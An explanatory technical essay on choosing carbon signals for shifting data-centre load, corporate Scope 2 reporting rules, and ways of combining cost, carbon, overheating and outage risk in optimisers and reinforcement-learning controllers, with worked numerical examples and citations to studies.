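Moving computing jobs to regions where the grid has a lower average carbon intensity can increase emissions. Lindberg and colleagues simulated this on a standard test grid with 73 nodes, three regions and 11 data centres of 400 MW each. Each centre could raise or lower its load by 20 MW. The regions' average intensities were 0.15, 0.42 and 0.55 t/MWh, so the optimiser moved 80 MW towards the regions with lower averages. Emissions in that hour rose from 3,977.1 to 3,980.7 tonnes, or 0.09%. When the optimiser used locational marginal intensity instead, emissions fell by 2.29%.

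The increase is tiny, but the goal was a decrease. A region with a low average carbon intensity may still have no clean power to spare, or its lines may be unable to carry that power to the data centre.

That result came from a single operating point, and the average signal did better over a longer period. *A Guide to Reducing Carbon Emissions through Data Center Geographical Load Shifting* (Lindberg, Abdennadher and colleagues, 2021) simulated the same test grid over a year, with four 250 MW data centres that could each shift a fifth of their load. Following the average signal usually helped, and cut emissions by 0.68% over the year, the same as following the local electricity price. Following the locational marginal emissions rate cut them by 1.44%. In both studies data centres made up a far larger share of demand than on most real grids, so the percentages don't apply to those grids.

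Even the marginal signal promised more than it delivered. The optimiser expected it to cut emissions by 2.45%, because it assumed that every megawatt moved would have the same effect as the first. This is a bad assumption to give an optimiser. If the benefit per megawatt never shrinks, the best plan is to move as much load as the limits allow, even when two sites' rates barely differ. Lindberg, Lesieutre and Roald (2022), in *Using Geographic Load Shifting to Reduce Carbon Emissions*, found that such large shifts sometimes raised emissions. They added a penalty that grows with the square of each shift Δ*P*<sub>i</sub>:

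$$\min_{\Delta P} \sum_i \lambda_i\,\Delta P_i + \gamma \sum_i (\Delta P_i)^2$$

With the best value of *γ*, the data centres moved less than half as much load as they did with no penalty, and the grid's emissions were lower.

### The case against marginal signals

These simulations use a complete model of the grid, which no data-centre operator has. Operators have to buy or build an estimate of marginal carbon intensity instead. Wiesner and Kao (2025), in *Moving Beyond Marginal Carbon Intensity*, argue that such estimates are good for neither accounting nor scheduling. Nobody can observe which plant would have responded to a change in demand that didn't happen. Providers infer it with statistical models trained on past prices and plant behaviour, and different models can give very different results. WattTime, a major provider of these estimates, acknowledges that it is hard to tell which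 model is most accurate. Electricity Maps, another large provider, has stopped offering marginal signals.

Marginal signals are also volatile. West, Moawad and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of the Potential of Carbon-Aware Execution for Scientific Workflows*, plotted both signals for northern Texas on the same weekday one week apart. The average followed a similar pattern on both days, while the marginal rate changed a lot between them. The choice of signal also greatly affects a job's estimated footprint. Their estimate for a bioinformatics job that used 21 kWh was 4.3 kg of CO<sub>2</sub> with the average signal and 15.0 kg with the marginal one. PJM's published marginal signal changes often even within an hour. Shi and Yan sorted its values into four bands that roughly correspond to fuels, and found that consecutive five-minute readings fell in the same band less than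 half the time.

A simpler objection to using marginal rates for accounting is that the emissions they assign to consumers don't sum to the grid's actual emissions. When gas sets the marginal rate on a grid with a lot of nuclear power, applying the gas rate to all consumption gives a total far above what the power stations emitted. In a test-system study by Gorka and colleagues, which Shi and Yan summarise, accounting by locational marginal rates assigned more than twice the grid's actual emissions.

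Wiesner and Kao would rather have grid operators publish excess power, the electricity that plants could supply but nobody is using. An optimiser could use this figure to see how much load it can add before another plant has to start, which it can't learn from a marginal rate. In their invented example, a coal plant that can't slow down quickly has power to spare from 3 to 8 a.m., yet the marginal signal stays high and discourages its use. This seems to be an objection to how people estimate the marginal rate rather than to the concept, because the true marginal rate in those hours is zero if extra demand wouldn't make the coal plant burn more.

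Excess power can also be a misleading signal. In the year-long simulation by Lindberg and colleagues, following the amount of unused low-carbon capacity in each region raised emissions by 0.14%, the only one of the four signals to do so. The problem they identified is that line limits can keep a data centre from reaching the spare power. Their measure was broader than Wiesner and Kao's, since it also counted idle hydro, nuclear and storage, but the same problem applies to any regional total.

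Defenders of marginal signals reply that average rates measure the wrong quantity. *Routing LLM Inference to the Cleanest Grid in Real Time* (2026) argues that average rates systematically misstate the effect of any decision that moves load between regions or hours. *CATS* (2026), which describes a simulator for scheduling AI jobs, makes the same argument, since only the marginal plants change their output when load moves. The reasoning is sound, and an imprecise marginal estimate may still be more useful than an exact average. But neither study can show that its estimates are precise enough, because both use the same marginal signal to schedule jobs and to calculate the savings, so any error in the signal would affect both.

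### A different signal each day

A better test is to rerun the electricity market with the changed load and count what the power stations emit. Chen, Hasegawa and colleagues did this for Texas in *Reducing electric grid emissions using flexible data centers* (2026). The team, from Google and the consultancy Electric Power Engineers, used a close replica of the state's day-ahead market with nearly 8,900 nodes, calibrated to 2023. They added a 400 MW data centre that could run at 480 MW for nine hours a day if it ran at 320 MW for another nine, so its daily energy use stayed the same. They used each signal only to rank the hours from best to worst. They tried one site in the windy north and another in the east, where most generation comes from coal or gas.

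| How the data centre chose its hours | Emissions saved, northern site (thousand t a year) | Emissions saved, eastern site (thousand t a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Average intensity of the Texas grid | 10.9 | −8.8 |
| WattTime's marginal estimate | 10.2 | 1.6 |
| Wind and solar output in the local zone | 17.8 | −4.3 |
| Local electricity price | 20.8 | 6.3 |
| Whichever signal suits the day | 42.9 | 18.9 |
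| Best possible with full knowledge of the market | 65.4 | 36.4 |

The average signal, which Google's carbon-aware scheduler has used, raised emissions at the eastern site. That supports the defenders of marginal signals. But at the northern site, the marginal estimate available to operators did no better than the average, which supports Wiesner and Kao. Locational marginal rates computed inside the simulator did better than each signal available to operators. Following those rates would have raised the northern data centre's electricity bill by 6%, while following the price would have cut it by 13%.

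The resulting proposal is to "cherry-pick" a signal for each day, because prices are a good carbon signal only on some days. Wind and solar farms often offer their power at or below zero, while fossil plants rarely bid below $10 per MWh. A very low price therefore usually means that renewable power is going to waste, so using more electricity then costs and emits little. When prices stay high all day, they hardly distinguish coal from gas.

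In the cooler months, the rule for the northern site uses the local price as its signal if the next day's lowest price is under $2 per MWh, and local wind and solar output otherwise. In summer, it uses the price if the next day's lowest price is under $10 per MWh, and otherwise WattTime's estimate, which better separates hours when coal responds from hours when gas does. Where the local zone has little renewable power, the rule keeps the load flat on some summer days.

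This saved two to three times as much as following the price every day. The team chose the price thresholds on 364 days of data and tested them on the remaining day, repeating this for every day of the year. This guards against fitting a single unusual day, but the results may not hold for other years if 2023 was unusual. Thresholds inferred from market records, without the simulator, saved only about 4% less at the northern site. The simulation assumes that the data centre has accurate day-ahead forecasts and that no other large load follows the same rule. If several gigawatts of load followed it, they could use up the spare wind power and change which plants respond.

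Chen and colleagues also tried a fixed schedule that used more power overnight and less from noon to 9 p.m. It cut electricity costs almost as much as following the price, but it raised emissions because cheap coal plants ran more at night.

### What companies have to report

An operator's choice of signal also depends on the figure its company publishes. Most companies follow the GHG Protocol, accounting rules that many regulators and disclosure schemes build on. "Scope 2" covers emissions from purchased electricity, heat, steam and cooling. According to GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026), the rules in force since 2015 require companies to report two Scope 2 totals. The location-based total multiplies the company's electricity use by the average carbon intensity of the grids where it operates. The market-based total counts the emissions from the electricity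 the company has contracted to buy, including through renewable power certificates.

Suppose a data centre in Virginia adds 100 MWh of use on a January night and buys certificates for 100 MWh of solar power generated on a summer afternoon. At the average rates in the PJM study, its location-based total is 35 tonnes and its market-based total is zero, while the extra use causes about 65 tonnes of emissions. The first two figures follow the accounting rules, but neither measures how the decision changed emissions. The solar contract may have helped to get a solar farm built, but it didn't affect which plants increased their output that night.

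This matters when someone makes a reported figure the objective. The current rules call for companies to match certificates only "as close as possible" in time to their electricity use, and many match them over a year. With yearly matching, every hour counts the same, so an optimiser can't lower market-based emissions by moving load to another hour. The same is true of the location-based total if the company uses a yearly average emission rate.

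The GHG Protocol has proposed making large companies match certificates to their electricity use hour by hour, and buy only from plants that could plausibly deliver power to them. An optimiser would then shift load towards the hours when the company's contracted wind and solar farms are producing. That lowers real emissions if those farms would otherwise waste power, but if the grid would have used all of it, a fossil plant still supplies the extra load. The proposal drew little support in a consultation that ended in January 2026, particularly from companies and industry groups, which together with consultants sent 62% of the responses. Respondents also disagreed about whether shifting load to cleaner hours reduces emissions at all.

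In July 2026 the organisation's standards board asked for further work on several ways of reporting contracts. It plans another consultation in the second quarter of 2027 and a final standard, joint with the International Organization for Standardization, in the last quarter of 2028. Meanwhile, GHG Protocol (2026) advises companies that want to go further to report physical emissions, contractual emissions and the effects of their actions separately, without subtracting one from another. Some disclosure rules will change sooner. Wright (2026), in *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate '100% renewable' tariffs*, reports that the Science Based Targets initiative, which sets standards for companies' climate targets, will require major energy users to disclose how closely their use matches renewable generation hour by hour.

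### Matching the signal to the decision

No signal suits every decision, because the decisions involve different comparisons.

| Decision | Suitable signal | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Move up to about 50 MW to another hour | Marginal intensity at the site's location | Hard to forecast and to check |
| Move hundreds of megawatts | Directional intensity for that size and direction | Grid operators don't publish it yet |
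| Choose where to build a site | Long-run marginal intensity, which includes power plants built or closed as a result | Depends on forecasts of construction |
| Report a share of the grid's emissions | Average intensity | Doesn't measure the effect of a decision |
| Report what the company has bought | Emission rates in its contracts | Power may come from another hour or place |

The 50 MW in the first row comes from the PJM model, where the marginal rate was within 10% of the true figure in about nine hours out of ten. The limit may be much lower on a congested grid. Nilges and colleagues, whom Shi and Yan cite, found that marginal rates in a model of the German grid mostly stayed exact for changes of only about 5 MW. For larger loads, a grid operator could calculate directional intensities by solving the model it already runs once more for each size and direction of change. Until then,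 operators can cap or penalise large shifts, or use a rule tested in a simulation of their own grid.

New sites need a long-term carbon signal because a load that runs for 20 years changes which power plants get built. Chen and colleagues point to modelling in which short-run marginal rates did worse than averages over several years, because the short-run rates treat the set of power plants as fixed. The Center for Resource Solutions raised a similar objection in the GHG Protocol's consultation on measuring the effects of actions. In *CRS GHG Protocol Consequential Consultation Responses* (2026), it said that the proposed formula covered only the short-term effects of zero-emission projects on existing plants.

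A cooling plant with an ice tank usually shifts a few megawatts at most, so a local marginal forecast is the natural choice. The forecast doesn't need to be very accurate, but the difference in marginal rate between the two hours has to be large enough to offset the emissions from the extra electricity that ice-making uses. In the earlier example, making ice at noon takes a third more electricity than cooling on demand at 6 p.m., so noon is cleaner only if its marginal rate is less than three-quarters of the evening rate. Moving from an hour when coal responds to one when efficient gas does easily meets that condition. If the same gas plant responds in both hours, the optimiser should cool on demand instead of using the tank.

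## Deciding what to maximise, what to limit and what ranks first

Once an operator has measures for cost, carbon, service and other objectives, someone has to decide how to combine them. Different methods can lead an optimiser to different settings from the same measurements.

Suppose a facility manager must choose one of three cooling settings for the coming year. The settings might differ in how much spare chiller capacity the plant keeps running. Overheating minutes are minutes when the air entering the servers is too warm. The figures are invented.

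| Setting | Cost (thousand $ a year) | Overheating (minutes a year) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 2 |
| B | 88 | 12 |
| C | 80 | 14 |

All three are Pareto-efficient, meaning no other setting is better on one measure without being worse on the other. A manager could reasonably want any of them. B would be the obvious choice if the customers' contract allowed 12 minutes a year.

### Adding the aims up

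The most common method is a weighted sum. If setting *x* costs *c*(*x*) and causes *h*(*x*) minutes of overheating, the optimiser solves

$$\min_x\; c(x) + w\,h(x)$$

where the weight *w* is the price of one overheating minute. Almost any solver can handle this, the exchange rate is in plain view, and with positive weights the winner is always Pareto-efficient.

But no weight makes the optimiser choose B. B beats A only if a minute costs less than $1,200, because it saves $12,000 but adds 10 minutes. It beats C only if a minute costs more than $4,000, because it costs $8,000 more and avoids only 2 minutes. As the manager raises the weight from zero, the optimiser stays with C until about $1,670 a minute, then switches directly to A.

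On a graph of cost against minutes, B lies above the straight line from A to C. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) make the general point that where the curve of Pareto-efficient options bends this way, no linear weighting favours the options in the bend.

This matters less if the plant can switch settings during the year. If costs and minutes build up evenly, two months at A and ten at C would give 12 minutes for about $83,300, which is cheaper than B. But a weighted sum can't single out that mixture either, because at the one weight where A and C tie, every mixture of them ties too, and at any other weight the optimiser uses only A or only C.

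An objective can also include a goal but give it too little weight to influence decisions much. *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Carbon-Aware AI Data Centers* (Lee, Prabawa and colleagues, 2026) simulates a local grid whose operator minimises line losses plus a weight times carbon emissions. The carbon term had little effect until its weight reached about 0.1, above which emissions fell and losses rose. The team used 0.01, so carbon hardly affected which generators ran.

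### Limiting one aim and minimising the other

The manager can instead minimise cost and put a limit *L* on overheating:

$$\min_x\; c(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(x) \le L$$

A limit of 12 minutes selects B. People often find a limit easier to name than a price, and service contracts usually contain limits already.

This method has problems too. Tightening the limit from 12 minutes to 11 forces the manager to pay $12,000 more for A, and no setting meets a limit of 1 minute. The method also gives no weight to staying well inside the limit, so the optimiser would choose a setting with 12 minutes at $87,900 over one with 3 minutes at $88,000.

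A limit that affects the choice also implies a price, whether or not anyone has named one. Write *V*(*L*) for the lowest cost achievable under limit *L*. The shadow price of the limit is what relaxing it by one unit would save, or for very small changes

$$\mu(L) = -\frac{dV}{dL}$$

A second plant can run at any level of overheating, *h* minutes, at a cost of 76 + 48/*h* thousand dollars a year. Under a limit of *L* minutes it costs 76 + 48/*L*, so the shadow price is 48/*L*² thousand dollars per minute. The shadow price is $3,000 per minute at a limit of 4 minutes and $12,000 at a limit of 2. A manager who insists on 2 minutes is paying as if overheating did at least $12,000 of damage per minute at the margin.

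At this plant, limits and weights are interchangeable, because a weight of $3,000 a minute also leads to exactly 4 minutes. They aren't interchangeable at the first plant, where the shadow price changes in steps. Relaxing the limit there from 12 minutes to 13 saves nothing, while relaxing it from 12 to 14 saves $8,000, an average of $4,000 a minute.

Many solvers report shadow prices, which operators can use to find inconsistent limits. Suppose the shadow price is $12,000 a minute in one server room and $300 in an identical room. Allowing one more minute of overheating in the first room and one fewer in the second saves roughly $11,700 without changing the total. A limit that doesn't affect the choice has a shadow price of zero. A high shadow price on a safety limit indicates how much a better chiller might be worth, but it isn't a reason to relax the limit.

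Shadow prices also explain when a soft limit works. *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025) replaces each hard limit with a penalty on the amount of the breach, so that the controller always has some solution. For the manager's problem this gives

$$\min_x\; c(x) + \beta \max\bigl(0,\; h(x) - L\bigr)$$

With *L* at 12 minutes, the optimiser selects B if the penalty *β* is above $4,000 a minute and C if it is below. Khojaste and colleagues' charge for each degree above 27°C works this way. With a bent penalty, the optimiser can select B where it can't with a weighted sum, because the penalty applies only after the first 12 minutes.

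### Putting one aim first

Strict ranking, which mathematicians call lexicographic order because dictionaries sort words this way, avoids prices altogether. The optimiser does as well as it can on the first aim and uses the second only to break ties. *Blameless and Optimal Control under Prioritized Safety Constraints* (2023) gives the usual procedure for aims *q*<sub>1</sub> to *q*<sub>m</sub>. For each *j* in turn, solve

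$$\min_x\; q_j(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad q_i(x) \le q_i^{*} \;\text{ for all } i < j$$

where *q*<sub>i</sub>* is the best value found for aim *i*.

Ranking overheating first always selects A, even if A cost $10 million, and ranking cost first always selects C, even if C overheated for a month. Nobody has to set an exchange rate between the aims, and no gain on a lower aim can justify a loss on a higher one. But measured quantities rarely tie exactly, so in practice the second aim may never affect the choice.

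Engineers therefore allow a small tolerance on the first aim. *Distributed Multi-Step Model Predictive Control for Consensus* (2026) recommends a very small one, because solvers round their answers. A larger tolerance changes the decision, so the optimiser selects B if the manager accepts up to 10 minutes more than the best achievable, and C if the manager accepts up to 12. *Hierarchical Task Model Predictive Control for Sequential Mobile Manipulation Tasks* (2026) tested tolerances of 1 mm and 1 cm on a robot whose first priority was moving its hand along a path and whose second was positioning its base. The looser tolerance could improve the second task at the expense of the first.

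Another option is to rank an aim first only until it reaches a threshold. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, give a formal definition. In the manager's terms, setting *x* is better than setting *y* if

$$h(y) > L \;\text{ and }\; h(x) < h(y), \qquad \text{or} \qquad h(x),\,h(y) \le L \;\text{ and }\; c(x) < c(y)$$

With a threshold of 12 minutes, this selects B, as the limit did. But if hotter weather raised the figures to 15, 25 and 27 minutes, no option would meet the limit and the optimiser would have no answer, while threshold ranking would select A as the least bad. The rule is still abrupt at the threshold. If B caused 12.1 minutes of overheating, six seconds too many, the optimiser would select A, which costs $12,000 more.

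### Limiting the chance of a breach

The figures in the table could be averages, with good and bad years behind them. A chance constraint limits how often the bad years may happen:

$$\Pr\bigl[h(x) > L\bigr] \le p$$

Suppose A and C overheat by the same amount every year, while B's overheating comes from a rare fault. B overheats for 2 minutes in nine years out of ten and for 102 minutes in the tenth, an average of 12 minutes a year. If the manager accepts a 15% chance of exceeding 12 minutes in a year, the optimiser selects B. If the manager accepts only a 5% chance, it selects A. C is ruled out in both cases because it exceeds 12 minutes every year.

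This suits faults and weather, which no setting can rule out entirely. But the constraint doesn't measure the size of a breach, so B would pass the 15% test even with 10,000 minutes in the tenth year. Small probabilities are also hard to check. An operator who promises no more than one breach in a thousand years is relying almost entirely on a model.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) takes size into account by averaging the worst cases. For the worst fraction *q* of years,

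$$\text{CVaR}_q(h) = \min_{\zeta}\left[\zeta + \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}\max(h - \zeta,\, 0)\right]$$

The best *ζ* is the number of minutes at which the worst fraction begins, and the second term adds the average excess beyond it. With *q* at 10%, the measure is 2 minutes for A, 102 for B and 14 for C, so a limit of 20 minutes rules out B and selects C. Two reasonable ways of guarding against bad years therefore lead to different conclusions about which of the two cheaper settings is acceptable.

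### Showing people the options

The manager could also postpone the trade-off, ask the software for every Pareto-efficient option, and then choose. These are the settings *x* for which no other setting *y* has

$$c(y) \le c(x) \;\text{ and }\; h(y) \le h(x), \quad \text{with at least one of them strictly smaller}$$

The software can find these options by minimising cost under one overheating limit after another. If it tried many weights instead, it would miss B. With all three listed, the manager can see that moving from A to B saves $12,000 for 10 extra minutes of overheating, and moving from B to C saves $8,000 for 2.

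Vamplew and colleagues favour this approach. In their scheme, the software works out a policy for each possible trade-off, chooses one, and carries it out. An overseer reviews the outcome and can change the trade-off without retraining the system.

The number of Pareto-efficient combinations grows quickly, and four aims with ten levels each could produce up to 670. A controller that acts every five minutes also can't ask a manager to choose each time. In practice, people choose one combination in advance, and engineers turn it into limits or weights for the controller to apply.

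### When a plant can't meet all its limits

Refineries and chemical plants have used model predictive control longer and more widely than data centres have. Badgwell and Qin's *Model-Predictive Control in Practice* presents the basic algorithm as a sequence of three optimisation problems. Typically, the software estimates the plant's current state, finds the best steady operating point within the limits, and then plans how to move there. If a machine fails or the weather turns hot, there may be no operating point that meets all the limits. If all the limits are hard, the controller then has no command to send, and a backup controller has to take over.

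Engineers have long dealt with this by ranking the limits in advance. The controller first looks for a solution that meets all of them. If there isn't one, it drops the lowest-ranked limit and tries again, then the next lowest, until it finds a solution. Economic targets are usually dropped first, then comfort or product quality, and limits that protect equipment last. Physical limits, such as how far a valve can open, are never dropped because the equipment can't exceed them.

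A controller doesn't have to abandon a limit altogether. *Augmented Lagrangian methods for convex optimization with priority constraints* (2026) describes a more careful rule. If *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>2</sub> are the amounts by which the plant breaks its higher- and lower-ranked limits, the software solves

$$s_1^{*} = \min s_1, \qquad \text{then} \qquad s_2^{*} = \min s_2 \;\text{ subject to }\; s_1 = s_1^{*}$$

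and only then uses what freedom remains to improve the objective.

Ranked limits have the same weakness as ranked aims, because a controller will breach a lower limit by a large amount to reduce the breach of a higher one slightly. Suppose a data centre has an air temperature limit of 27°C and, ranked below it, a power limit of 900 kW that keeps down the monthly demand charge. On a hot day one chiller fails. The plant can now cool the air only to 30°C at 900 kW, or to 28°C with unlimited power, which takes at least 1,100 kW. The controller minimises the temperature breach first and the power breach second, so it runs at 28°C and 1,100 kW, exceeding the limits by 1°C and 200 kW. If running at 28.1°C would have taken only 1,000 kW, the controller would still use the extra 100 kW to avoid the last tenth of a degree.

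Solving the problem again for each dropped limit also takes time. *Priority-Driven Safe Model Predictive Control Approach to Autonomous Driving Applications* (2025) trains a neural network for each combination of relaxed limits to predict whether a solution exists. A cooling plant changes far more slowly than a car, so its controller usually has time to solve the problem several times.

### Can one reward number express priorities?

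A reinforcement-learning controller normally has a single reward to maximise. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) argue that maximising such a reward could produce all the abilities associated with intelligence. They say that a single number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. In a reply, Vamplew and colleagues object that linear weights miss some good compromises and that no single number can represent a strict ranking.

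Skalse and Abate proved part of the objection for rewards that depend only on the current state and action. They showed that if a single reward of this kind can reproduce a ranking of policies built from several separate rewards, then some weighted sum of those rewards can too. No weighted sum reproduces strict ranking or threshold ranking, so no single reward does either, except in trivial cases such as a threshold that every policy meets.

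No single reward can represent the rule "minimise cost, provided that average overheating is no more than 12 minutes a year". Suppose the manager tosses a coin in January to decide between A and C. The rule ranks A above C, because C breaks the limit. It also ranks the coin toss above A, because the toss averages 8 minutes of overheating, which is within the limit, and its average cost of $90,000 is lower than A's. With a single reward, the toss is worth the average of what A and C are worth. If A is worth more than C, that average is below A, so the toss can't rank above A.

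Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) use an example of this kind in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. They prove that a single reward can represent a set of preferences if and only if those preferences satisfy five axioms, four of them the standard axioms of expected-utility theory and the fifth about timing. The rule breaks the independence axiom, which says that if you prefer one option to another, mixing both with the same third option shouldn't reverse your preference.

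Supporters of a single reward can answer that the rule is a strange thing to want, because it doesn't help a customer whose servers overheat for 14 minutes that the coin might have landed the other way. If the manager wants every single year to stay within 12 minutes, one score per year can express that by subtracting the cost, plus a large penalty if the year's total is above 12. The coin toss then ranks below A. But this penalty depends on the running total, so a reward given every five minutes can express it only if the controller's state includes the minutes used so far. Bowling and colleagues similarly suggest adding information to the state for a risk-averse goal.

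A very large weight can also imitate strict ranking. If each minute of overheating is weighted at $1 million, the optimiser puts avoiding overheating first in almost every real decision. It departs from strict ranking only when avoiding a minute of overheating would cost more than $1 million, and most operators would probably want that exception.

Silver and colleagues note that a designer can always choose a reward that induces a particular behaviour, and Skalse and Abate agree that any fixed policy without random choices is the best one under some reward. For example, a reward could give the controller points for choosing B. But then the designer has to know in advance that B is the right choice, which the optimiser was supposed to work out. A learning controller also rarely finds the best policy, so the reward needs to rank imperfect policies correctly too.

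Skalse and Abate contradict Silver and colleagues more directly on risk. They prove that, with the discount rates normally used in reinforcement learning, no per-step reward can reproduce any of the standard risk-averse versions of a total score in every environment. A per-step reward may be able to do so in a particular environment, but the designer then needs to know that environment in detail.

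Some requirements concern what the plant must be able to do, even if it never does it. Skalse and Abate's example is "you should always be able to return to the start state". Similarly, a cooling plant might always need to be able to start a spare chiller within five minutes. If the spare is never needed during training, a controller rewarded only for cost and temperature receives no less reward for leaving it unready. A designer could list every state in which the spare is ready and penalise all others, but a change to the pipework may make that list wrong.

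Vamplew and colleagues make a practical point that probably matters more to an infrastructure operator than the theorem does. When a controller keeps its aims separate, an engineer can find out which one led to a bad decision and what a different trade-off would have done. A single total doesn't contain that information, but operators who use one reward can recover part of it by recording each term separately. They can also keep limits outside the reward, though a learning controller then needs training methods designed to handle those limits.

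### Where two 2026 designs put each aim

Lee and colleagues put nearly everything into one reward. Their simulated controller spreads AI jobs over three data centres, delays some of them and sets the cooling-air temperature. At each step it receives

$$R = c_1 W - c_2\,\text{bill} - c_3\,\text{carbon} - c_4 D_{\text{train}} - c_5 D_{\text{inf}}$$

where *W* is the amount of computing done and each *D* is a number of dropped jobs, either for training AI models or for answering users (inference).

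Liu, Figini and Paolone (2026), in *Real-Time Control of Sustainable Data Centers*, put most of the aims into money and service into limits. They simulated a small site with a 50 kW data centre, solar panels, a battery and equipment that reuses waste heat. Every 15 minutes a planning controller minimises

$$(1-\beta)\,\mathbb{E}[\Pi] + \beta\,\text{CVaR}(\Pi), \qquad \beta = 0.25$$

Here *Π* is the cost in euros for the rest of the day. It is the sum of electricity trading, penalties for departing from the agreed power schedule, battery wear and carbon at €265 a tonne, minus income from selling heat. A second controller follows the plan minute by minute.

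| Aim | Lee and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Weighted term in the reward | Main objective |
| Carbon | Weighted term in the reward | Price per tonne, added to cost |
| Energy | Only through the bill and carbon | Only through cost and carbon |
| Service to users | Penalty for each dropped job | Hard limit on response time |
| Work that can wait | Penalty for each dropped job | Must all be finished by the end of the day |
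| Equipment temperature | Hard limit of 27°C on air entering the racks | Hard limits on component temperatures |
| Grid | Hard limits on voltage | Hard limit on imports, penalty for leaving the schedule |
| Bad luck | No term | One quarter of the weight on the costliest scenarios |
| Injury to people | No term or limit | No term or limit |

The treatment of service makes the biggest difference. When Lee and colleagues included carbon, emissions over a simulated day fell from 12.09 to 9.77 tonnes, but the number of dropped jobs rose from 45 to 419. The job arrival rates imply about 182,000 jobs that day, so a contract to complete 99.9% of them would have allowed 182 drops. The schedule without the carbon aim would have met that contract, and the carbon-aware one would have broken it. A limit on dropped jobs would have prevented this, whereas a penalty leaves the optimiser free to trade jobs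 for carbon. (The total also counts a lost training run the same as a lost search.)

Emissions per megawatt-hour fell by only about 1% under the cleaner schedule, so nearly all of the reduction in emissions came from using less electricity. The amount of computing done fell by 7%. The team used the average carbon intensity at each point on the grid, so the reported cut doesn't measure how much the grid's emissions would change.

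Lee and colleagues chose the weights by trial, settling on a ratio of cost weight to carbon weight of 0.02, which they considered balanced because neither aim dominated. A higher ratio lowered the bill and raised emissions. Outsiders will find such a ratio hard to judge because it depends on the units and scaling of each term. Liu and colleagues' €265 a tonne is easier to dispute because anyone can compare it with other carbon prices.

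Even a clear price achieves little if the limits leave few choices. When Liu and colleagues raised the carbon price to €1,000 a tonne for an overcast winter day, emissions from grid electricity fell by about 3%, or 1 kg. The limits left few choices because users' requests had to run immediately, the waiting work had to finish that day, and the battery had to end the day with as much charge as it started with.

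The planning controller also can't relax the response-time or temperature limits to lower the bill, because Liu and colleagues first calculated the lowest power the data centre needs for each workload while meeting those limits, then gave the planner only the resulting power figures. But the planner also can't provide the shadow prices of those limits, so an operator wouldn't learn from it whether a slightly slower response would save a lot of money.

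Liu and colleagues' allowance for bad luck covers only the risk of expensive days and leaves hot days to the hard limits. It may also be weaker than it looks, because the printed formula divides by 1 − *α* with *α* set to 0.1, which would average the worst 90% of scenarios instead of the worst 10%. However, they describe *α* as the tail probability, so the error could be in the notation and not in the software.

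## Putting prices on outages, carbon and risk

Weights and penalties are numbers that somebody has to supply, and few people can say offhand what an outage or a tonne of carbon is worth. It is easier to say whether it is worth more or less than a given figure. Suppose a warmer setpoint saves *S* dollars a year and raises the yearly chance of a serious outage by Δ*p*. The change pays if the cost of an outage, *C*, satisfies

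$$C < \frac{S}{\Delta p}$$

If a change saves $200,000 but adds 0.1 percentage points of risk, the break-even cost is $200 million. A company that would lose a few million dollars can accept the change without studying its losses further, but a stock exchange might need to study them. Similarly, a load shift that costs $20,000 and avoids 300 tonnes of CO<sub>2</sub> is worthwhile only to someone who would pay at least $67 a tonne.

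Both answers depend on the other inputs. If the warmer setpoint adds a full percentage point of risk, the break-even cost drops to $20 million. If the load shift avoids only 200 tonnes because the carbon signal was wrong, the price rises to $100 a tonne.

### What an outage costs

In Uptime's 2026 survey, Donnellan and colleagues found that 47% of operators had had an outage with some impact in the past three years, and that 10% of those rated their worst one serious or severe. That implies roughly a 1.6% chance a year of a serious or severe outage for each organisation, many of which run several sites. No operator could detect an increase of 0.1 percentage points from its own records, because confirming it statistically would take hundreds of thousands of site-years. Any estimate of such an increase therefore has to come from an engineering model of what can fail and how fast the room would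 heat up.

Only 77 operators estimated the total cost of their most damaging outage. Of those, 29% put it under $100,000, 52% between $100,000 and $1 million, and 19% above $1 million. A year earlier, 43% had chosen the lowest band, but with samples this small, the rise in costs could be partly chance. Power problems were the main cause of 56% of recent outages, and a cooling setpoint has little influence on those.

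An average of such answers can be badly wrong. If typical losses in the three bands are $50,000, $400,000 and $2 million, the average is about $600,000. But if one outage in 500 costs $500 million, those outages add $1 million to the true average, more than all the others combined, and a survey of 77 would miss them six times out of seven.

Losses that large do happen. *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) lists two British ransomware attacks from 2025, which cost the retailer Marks & Spencer an estimated £300 million in sales and the carmaker Jaguar about £1.9 billion. No setpoint would have prevented either attack, but the list also includes a maintenance error that stopped the chillers at a CyrusOne data centre and disrupted trading on CME's financial markets for 11 hours.

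Outage costs can also grow much faster than the number of outages. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Analysis shows power outages cost US electricity customers billions*, major US power outages rose 40%, from 4,666 in 2018 to 6,533 in 2024, while the highest annual cost in any one state rose from $7.8 billion to $38.9 billion.

An operator can list a few sizes of outage, each with its own probability and cost, instead of using one average. This shows which size adds most to the expected cost. The operator also has to decide whose losses to include. The largest losses usually fall on the businesses whose applications go down, so a landlord who counts only refunds to tenants will accept risks that the tenants wouldn't.

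### Penalty prices on the power grid

Electricity markets have put prices on failure for decades. Sometimes the dispatch software that sets each plant's output can't meet demand without overloading a line, so it treats both requirements as soft limits. In simplified form it solves

$$\min \; \sum_k c_k\,g_k + V u + \sum_l \rho_l\,s_l$$

where *g*<sub>k</sub> is the output of plant *k* at cost *c*<sub>k</sub>, *u* is the demand left unserved and *s*<sub>l</sub> is the overload on line *l*. *V* is the value of lost load, the price of a megawatt-hour that customers wanted and didn't get. Each *ρ* is the price of overloading a line by a megawatt for an hour. If relieving the overload costs more than *ρ*, the software leaves the line overloaded.

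People sometimes change these prices during an emergency. On 16 September 2025, a major transmission failure in the southern part of the grid run by MISO, which covers much of the central United States, overloaded two other parts of the network. Operators raised the top penalty price for both to $8,000 per MWh, started 700 MW of generation and gave direct orders to a nuclear unit and three other large units. In *IMM Quarterly Report*, Milton (2026) of Potomac Economics, the market's independent monitor, credits the quick response with preventing blackouts.

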